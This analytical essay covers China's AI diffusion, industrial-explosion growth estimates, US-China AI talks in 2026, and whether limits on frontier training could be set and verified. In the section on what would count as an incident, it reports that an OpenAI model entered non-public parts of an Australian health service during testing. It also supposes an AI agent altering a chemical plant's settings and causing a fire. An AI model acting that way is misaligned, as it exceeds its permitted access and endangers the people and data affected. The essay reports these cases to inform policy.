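*Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), a shorter essay by Ding published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, sets out the evidence on China. China ranked 83rd in an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. Its businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and factory software. Ding counted a university as able to train ordinary AI engineers if it had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, only 29 Chinese universities met this test, compared with 159 American ones.

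The Soviet comparison is limited because Soviet factories answered to planners and faced little competition, whereas Chinese manufacturers that fall behind can lose customers to local rivals. The university test is more than five years old, and it counts a department with one published researcher the same as one with hundreds.

### Whether newer data support Ding

| Measure | China | United States | Ahead |
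|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 | China |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | 166 | 307 | United States |
| Organisations using generative AI, 2024 (SAS and Coleman Parkes) | 83% | 65% | China |
| Organisations using AI, 2025 (McKinsey) | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) | Level |
| Working-age people using AI, 2025 (Microsoft) | 15.4% | 26.3% | United States |

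The surveys in the table, which CSIS collected, contradict one another, partly because they count different things. SAS found that more Chinese organisations were using generative AI, but slightly more American ones had fully implemented it. Microsoft's estimate implies about 150 million Chinese users, while official Chinese figures for mid-2025 gave 515 million. The two figures must cover different ages and define "use" differently, and either difference could make China look ahead or behind.

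Robots are a better test because they are easier to count. The IFR's figures on robots per worker contradicted Ding's essay when the essay came out in 2024, but the corrected figures support it. China has more than five times as many robots as the United States but nearly ten times as many factory workers, so it has fewer robots per worker.

Other evidence from inside China also supports Ding's argument. Only about one in ten manufacturers above the official revenue threshold uses large models, and Chen and Rithmire find that AI deployment is concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai. Ding judges success by whether the technology reaches a small business in an inland province such as Qinghai, and China is still far from meeting that standard.

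Ding's figures cover one point in time, and China is changing quickly. Its robot density is rising, and McKinsey found that the share of organisations using AI in Greater China had grown from 19% to 56%. But North America's share grew slightly more, from 16% to 57%, so China wasn't catching up on that measure. Open models complicate the theory. Airbnb runs much of its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen, and the American coding company Cursor built an agent on a Kimi model. When an American business becomes more productive with a Chinese model, the US benefits from a Chinese invention. This fits Ding's point that inventors don't always gain the most, but it also suggests that a country can help its rivals by publishing its best work.

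### If AI could direct physical work

Ding's theory assumes that people have to fit each new technology into each workplace. If AI could take over both this task and the work itself, machines could build more machines, and the supply of human workers would no longer limit how fast an economy can grow. Researchers call this an industrial explosion. China's factories might then also matter because they could build those machines.

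*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought, divides this transformation into three phases. First, AI directs human workers. Next, robots build more robots and the factories that make them. Much later, machines assemble products atom by atom. The paper also discusses whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but still become the dominant industrial power.

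Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. If people consume nothing and all output goes back into production, the tables give an equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the output of every industry. Ax is the material and energy used up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The highest g that satisfies the equation is the economy's maximum growth rate.

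The calculation is simple with only one industry. Suppose making each dollar of output uses up 30 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of equipment, which leaves 60 cents. If it takes a dollar of equipment to make a dollar of output a year, the industry can grow at a rate of 0.6 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or a little over a year.

Binder's technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds realistic costs one at a time. The figures below assume that factories run day and night except during maintenance.

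| What the estimate includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice the cost of mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1 year |
| Time to deliver equipment and build factories | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| A share of output for people to consume | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The real economy grows far more slowly because it is pointless to build factories that nobody can staff. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Even with AGI, Binder expects total output to take several years to double at first, since today's economy makes few of the machines that an automated one would need. After that, even a short lead would have a large effect, because if output doubled every year, a country that started two years before its rival would produce four times as much.

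### What a fivefold lead in robots is worth

The same arithmetic converts China's lead in industrial robots into years. If one country has R times as many robots as another, it is log₂(R) doublings ahead. China has about five times as many as the United States, and log₂(5) is about 2.3. If robot stocks double every three years, the United States is about seven years behind. If they double every year, it is about 2.3 years behind. Faster growth shortens the lead in years, but the ratio stays at five to one as long as both countries grow at the same rate.

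China could lose its lead in robots if American labs are first to build AI that can run factories. If the US robot stock then doubled every year while China's stayed at 2 million, the US would eventually overtake China.

| Years after the American start | US robots | Chinese robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 million | 2 million |
| 1 | 0.8 million | 2 million |
| 2 | 1.6 million | 2 million |
| 3 | 3.2 million | 2 million |

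With its stock doubling every year, the United States catches up with China after 2.3 years. If China gets the same AI in year three and also starts doubling every year, the United States keeps a lead of 1.6 to one. Both figures assume that China's stock doesn't grow before it gets the AI, but in reality it would. If it kept doubling every three years by ordinary means, the United States would need a head start of about 3.5 years to draw level.

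The outcome therefore depends on how far behind Chinese AI is when the explosion begins. A delay of 100 days would let the US stock of robots grow by about 21%, and China would still have four times as many. If the 2026 estimates of the gap are right, Chinese industry could outweigh the American lead in models. This would not hold if American labs used AI to speed up their own research and widened the gap from months to years.

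### Materials, energy and the wrong robots

Binder estimates that mineral shortages would slow an industrial explosion only a little. Even if copper and nickel mines needed two or three times as much equipment because of poorer ores, growth would fall slightly, since mining is about 1% of output. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large would use most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar power and batteries, or to nuclear power, would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to roughly a year and a half.

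Energy would probably hold back the United States more than China. Binder expects electricity to be one of the slower parts of the economy to expand, with supply taking about four years to double. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. It added over 540 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, according to Chan, and in four years it has built as much capacity as the whole American grid has. About 80% of the 2025 additions were solar and wind, which produce less over a year than the same capacity of coal or nuclear, so the capacity figures somewhat overstate China's advantage.

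It is less clear that today's industrial robots, most of which repeat fixed movements, are the right thing to count. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* credits these mature machines, rather than humanoids, with the largest economic effects so far. But a welding arm bolted to the floor can't build another factory, even if a capable AI controls it. Binder estimates that every country starts with almost no autonomous robots.

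Capacity to make machines would be a better measure, because an economy growing as fast as possible would devote about 17% of its output to machinery, compared with 1% in the United States now. No simple count of that capacity exists for both countries, but annual robot installations give a rough idea of how quickly each can put new machines to work. China installs about nine times as many robots as the United States, a lead of 3.2 doublings. In Forethought's first phase, when AI directs people, the number of factory workers might matter most, and China's lead in factory workers is slightly larger than its lead in robot installations.

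These comparisons leave out America's allies. China has about 44% of the world's industrial robots, so the rest of the world has more. If the United States could count on factories in Japan, Germany and South Korea, much of China's advantage would disappear.

Robots would also need computing power, where China is weak. Binder uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly a quarter of what one current data-centre chip can do. Running 2 million robots around the clock would then take more than 500,000 chips. The Hudson Institute cites estimates that Huawei will probably make the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 top Nvidia chips in 2026, against 6.9 million for the United States. The brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, so the supply of chips might limit China's use of robots severely or not at all.

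All of this assumes that AI will be able to do nearly every job in factories, in mines and on building sites. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder replies that they are really predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. But the input-output tables can't show whether full automation will happen either. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

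Binder also sets aside the slow spread of technology, arguing that a few years' delay is a "rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for the long-run size of the economy but not for a contest between two countries, because with yearly doubling a delay of 2.3 years cancels a fivefold lead. A country whose small manufacturers lacked sensors, usable data or engineers could lose that much time after the AI was ready, unless the AI could fix those problems itself.

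## Industrial AI in talks and proposals on governing advanced AI

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither accepted any limit on the models it may train. But these talks are the most likely place for the two governments to negotiate such limits, and China's focus on industry could affect which limits it would accept.

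### The September agreement

Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese account as a single page with few details. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

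| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warning system | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |

The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) that Trump ordered the US government on 29 September to stop using "artificial intelligence", on the grounds that "artificial" means fake. Chinese officials don't seem to have adopted the new term. When the two presidents met again in November, Xi spoke of artificial intelligence and only Trump spoke of super intelligence, according to Xinhua's Chinese account.

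The choice of name could affect which systems the agreement covers. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, which would exclude everything now running in a factory. Trump uses the word to mean AI in general, which would include an agent that schedules production at a chemical plant.

The AI terms don't cover chip controls, distillation or the use of AI in industry. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the talks to include checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but that China's summary mentioned neither. Xi came closer to the subject of chips in his White House talks with Trump, where he said the two countries should each play to their strengths rather than guard against one another,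 according to Xinhua's Chinese report.

### What would count as an incident

The two governments have not published a threshold for using the channel, named the people who will staff it or explained what should happen after a warning. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

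Two cases from 2026 show how hard the threshold would be to set. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI said this happened during internal training and testing, and that it had no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The model was American and the victim Australian, so it is unclear whether Washington would have had any reason to tell Beijing. CCTV also cites a CNN report that an AI system led US forces to suspect a merchant ship of carrying nuclear material. They were preparing to board it when an officer checked the intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. If a similar mistake involved a Chinese ship, the two governments would need to talk within minutes.

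A factory accident could also qualify. Suppose an agent sold by a Chinese software company changes the settings at a chemical plant in Texas and starts a fire. American officials might suspect sabotage. A prompt message from Beijing could help, but the evidence would be in the company's records and the plant's logs, which neither government may have seen. A useful channel would therefore need a way to get technical data from companies quickly. China's "AI + Manufacturing" plan calls for guidelines on sharing risk information, but it covers reporting within China.

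It is also unclear whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already running. Bessent said in November that the two countries were still establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Bessent's account is more reliable because he took part in the negotiations.

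### The November round

Xi and President Biden agreed in 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two leaders affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI.

The first AI dialogue between China and the US took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, just before the Washington summit, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Discussing AI alongside tariffs and investment could help the two sides reach a bargain. But if AI safety becomes one item in a trade deal, either government could suspend the AI talks over a trade dispute about soybeans or magnets.

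EconoTimes reported that the governments still hadn't announced a date for the November round by 17 November. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news site Caixin, still described it as due that month. Neither government appears to have published a result since.

Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, when they met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent described a more specific understanding, that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments confirmed this, it would extend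 the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to all such decisions.

China's account was vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions. In the longer Chinese version, Trump lists super intelligence with farm products and energy as fields for cooperation, which suggests he was thinking of business as well as safety.

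The meeting left disagreements over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The American rule on renting advanced chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day of the meeting.

### China's own proposals

China's proposals for governing AI are as much about spreading the technology as about making it safe. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China wants to base in the city. China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at the same event. One of the plan's 13 points is mainly about safety, with measures such as risk testing and sharing information on threats. Most of the others promote development, including AI in manufacturing and farming, new data centres, open-source software and training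 for people in developing countries.

Chinese officials argue that unequal access to AI is itself a problem that governance should solve. Many developing countries have good reason to agree because they lack the chips, data and engineers to build their own systems. The approach also helps Chinese exporters. A country might accept Chinese help to build a data centre, run a free Chinese model in it and train its engineers on that model. When managers at one of its factories later want AI to inspect parts or schedule production, Chinese software will probably be the easiest to install, and they may then buy Chinese robots as well.

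The United States' July 2025 AI Action Plan has a similar commercial aim but different conditions. It promotes exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies.

China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators claim that these partnerships made the United States want talks. This claim is hard to verify and makes Beijing look good. The United States had its own reasons for wanting talks, including fear of incidents and of losing intellectual property.

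China's draft export controls would limit how far it shares its technology. A partner country could receive data centres and existing open models while Beijing controlled access to the most capable closed ones.

The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, gives Beijing another way to promote industrial AI. Xi told its summit in October 2024 that China had opened a China-BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation. The group also has an industrial innovation centre in Xiamen, China. In July 2025 its leaders called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and for developing countries to have fair access to the technology. India competes with China and has its own AI ambitions, so members may support these principles without buying Chinese systems.

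Technical standards could have a more lasting effect on factories. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. If a standard for robot data matches what Chinese machines already produce, Chinese companies can sell abroad with few changes while competitors have to redesign their software. In 2025 the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, published a standard for robots that assist older people at home, and China led its development. Such standards can make robots safer, for example by requiring common tests, but they don't address the risks of frontier AI.

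None of these proposals would cap the computing used to train a model or require AI labs to admit foreign inspectors. Because China hasn't offered such limits, any claim that it would accept them is an inference from its interests.

### Would limits on training cost China little?

China could accept limits on advanced AI, the argument goes, because it gains mainly from using AI in its economy. Factories need far less computing than frontier training, so a ceiling on the largest training runs would not affect them. On this view, China would give up little and would share the benefit of lower risk.

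The computing figures support the second step. If each training run were limited to 10²⁶ calculations, adapting an open model to steelmaking would use less than 1/50,000 of that limit. Few Chinese manufacturers use large models yet, and a stronger model wouldn't fix their poor data or missing sensors.

The weak point is that industrial models are derived from frontier ones. Suppose factories get models about as good as the frontier was 18 months earlier, and a two-year freeze on frontier training begins in January 2027. Factory models would keep improving until the middle of 2028 as they caught up with the last frontier models, then stand still for two years. In this simple case, the freeze delays factories by as long as it delays the labs, starting 18 months later.

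The loss would be smaller in practice, because engineers could keep improving sensors, datasets and small models during the freeze, and most factories would still be learning to use existing technology. The loss would be larger for humanoid robots and agents that handle unfamiliar tasks, because they depend more on general ability. The argument is therefore reasonable for a short pause or a high ceiling, but weaker for a long freeze.

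The first step, that China gains mainly from using AI, is also uncertain. Beijing keeps AGI as a longer-term option, and several leading Chinese labs want to build it. China would lose something by giving up that option, even if it never meant to build AGI quickly.

China's industrial strength could also make Americans less willing to accept limits on frontier AI. If frontier AI stopped advancing for two years and robot installations continued at their 2025 rates, Chinese factories would install about 708,000 industrial robots and American factories 77,000. An American negotiator could fairly object that the limit stops progress in frontier AI, where the United States leads, but not in industrial robotics, where China leads. China could answer that American companies would also remain free to buy robots.

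### Would limits lock in an American lead?

Chinese officials might fear the reverse, that a limit would keep China permanently behind. Whether it would depends on how the limit works. Suppose the largest American training run so far used 10²⁷ calculations and the largest Chinese one used 3 × 10²⁶. A common ceiling of 10²⁷ would stop the American lab from training anything larger but let the Chinese lab catch up. A rule that no lab may exceed its own previous record would preserve an American advantage of more than three to one.

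Even a common ceiling would leave American labs with some advantages. They have more chips for running copies of a finished model and for testing new methods, and a more efficient training method can produce a better model without more calculations. China would have a strong case for requesting more chips in exchange for accepting a ceiling. American officials would have an equally strong reason to refuse, because those chips would help China break the agreement.

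Industrial and frontier AI share these chips, at least in data centres. A thousand factories that used AI agents as heavily as ZTE's Nanjing plant would need the equivalent of about 50,000 H200s. In one well-connected data centre, running at 40% of their rated speed, those chips could train a model with 10²⁶ calculations in about 58 days. The same chips could therefore serve steel mills and later train a frontier model. Chips spread across a thousand factory sites would be much less useful for training, which requires very fast connections between them, and small computers beside the production line can't be used for it at all.

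Shared talent is a weaker objection. A factory needs engineers who understand its machines and can clean up its data, while a frontier lab needs specialists in training very large models. Some people could do both jobs, but a limit on the largest training runs wouldn't take engineers away from factories, and might even free some people to work there.

### Checking whether China complied

Neither government would accept a limit without some way to detect cheating. Inspectors could look for large groups of connected chips, unusual power use or missing equipment. They would probably need access to data centres, and both governments might refuse because the same buildings hold company secrets or are used for military work.

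Counting Chinese chips from outside is already difficult. The Hudson Institute cites low and high estimates of Huawei's 2026 output that differ by the equivalent of 98,000 top Nvidia chips. That is more than three times the number of slower H200s needed to train a frontier model in 100 days, so a country could hide a whole training run within the current margin of error. American export controls make counting harder by encouraging China to use its own chips, which leave no sales records with American suppliers.

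Partial verification may still be possible. China's draft export catalogue uses 10²⁶ training calculations as one of its thresholds, so Chinese officials will need some way to judge how much computing a company has used. An agreement could build on companies' records of computing use, with inspectors checking a sample against electricity use and equipment. Chan told EconoTimes that the two sides might begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, though mutual distrust could get in the way.

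Tracking chips is less useful for verification if labs can make large gains with small training runs. Inspectors might find every big data centre and still miss an important improvement in training methods. A ceiling on training compute would then need regular reductions, and each one would reopen the argument about who is ahead.

### The China argument in Washington

In the United States, competition with China is one of the main arguments against slowing down AI development. According to Berkowitz, Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI. On the day Trump endorsed minimum guardrails, he also said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

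Abiri criticises this reasoning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that it relies on three false promises: a lasting technical lead, faster innovation and better national security. He disputes the first by pointing out that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He reasons that a country shouldn't give up lasting protection for a lead that lasts only months.

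The narrowing gap is good evidence against a permanent lead, but it comes from tests of general chat models, and models with similar scores can differ greatly in their ability to hack or do research. A short lead could also be decisive if AI began to speed up its own development. People who expect that to happen soon have reason to value a lead of even 100 days. They also have more reason to worry about safety, because there would be less time to correct a mistake.

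In his November article for Caixin, Abiri applies the argument to the new talks. He welcomes the incident channel but notes that it only helps after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to turn next to what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That subject overlaps with the checks Bessent expected to raise, so it may be more realistic than a ceiling on training. Each country could run its own tests and tell the other what the tests covered, without revealing how the model works.

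More than 1,100 AI company employees proposed going further in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An international effort partly answers the China objection, since neither country would have to slow down alone if both could verify the pace. The tools would make an agreement possible, but China would still have to want one.

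Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause but suggests that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

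The waiting period shows how much the argument depends on the size of the American lead. If China is 100 days behind, as a manager at Alibaba's cloud business estimated, one wait that applied only to American labs could use up 60% to 90% of the lead, and two could eliminate it. These figures are probably upper limits, because labs could do other useful work while they waited. Chinese labs might also slow down, to the extent that they learn from American models. If the lead were a year, the same wait would use up a much smaller share of it.

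Trump's adviser David Sacks had a different objection to Amodei's plan, which Axios reported he called "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. The concern is reasonable, since a large lab can pay for tests and lawyers more easily than a start-up. A high threshold would reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers. It would also exempt nearly all industrial AI, so a company that adapts a model for steel mills would not face the tests or the wait.
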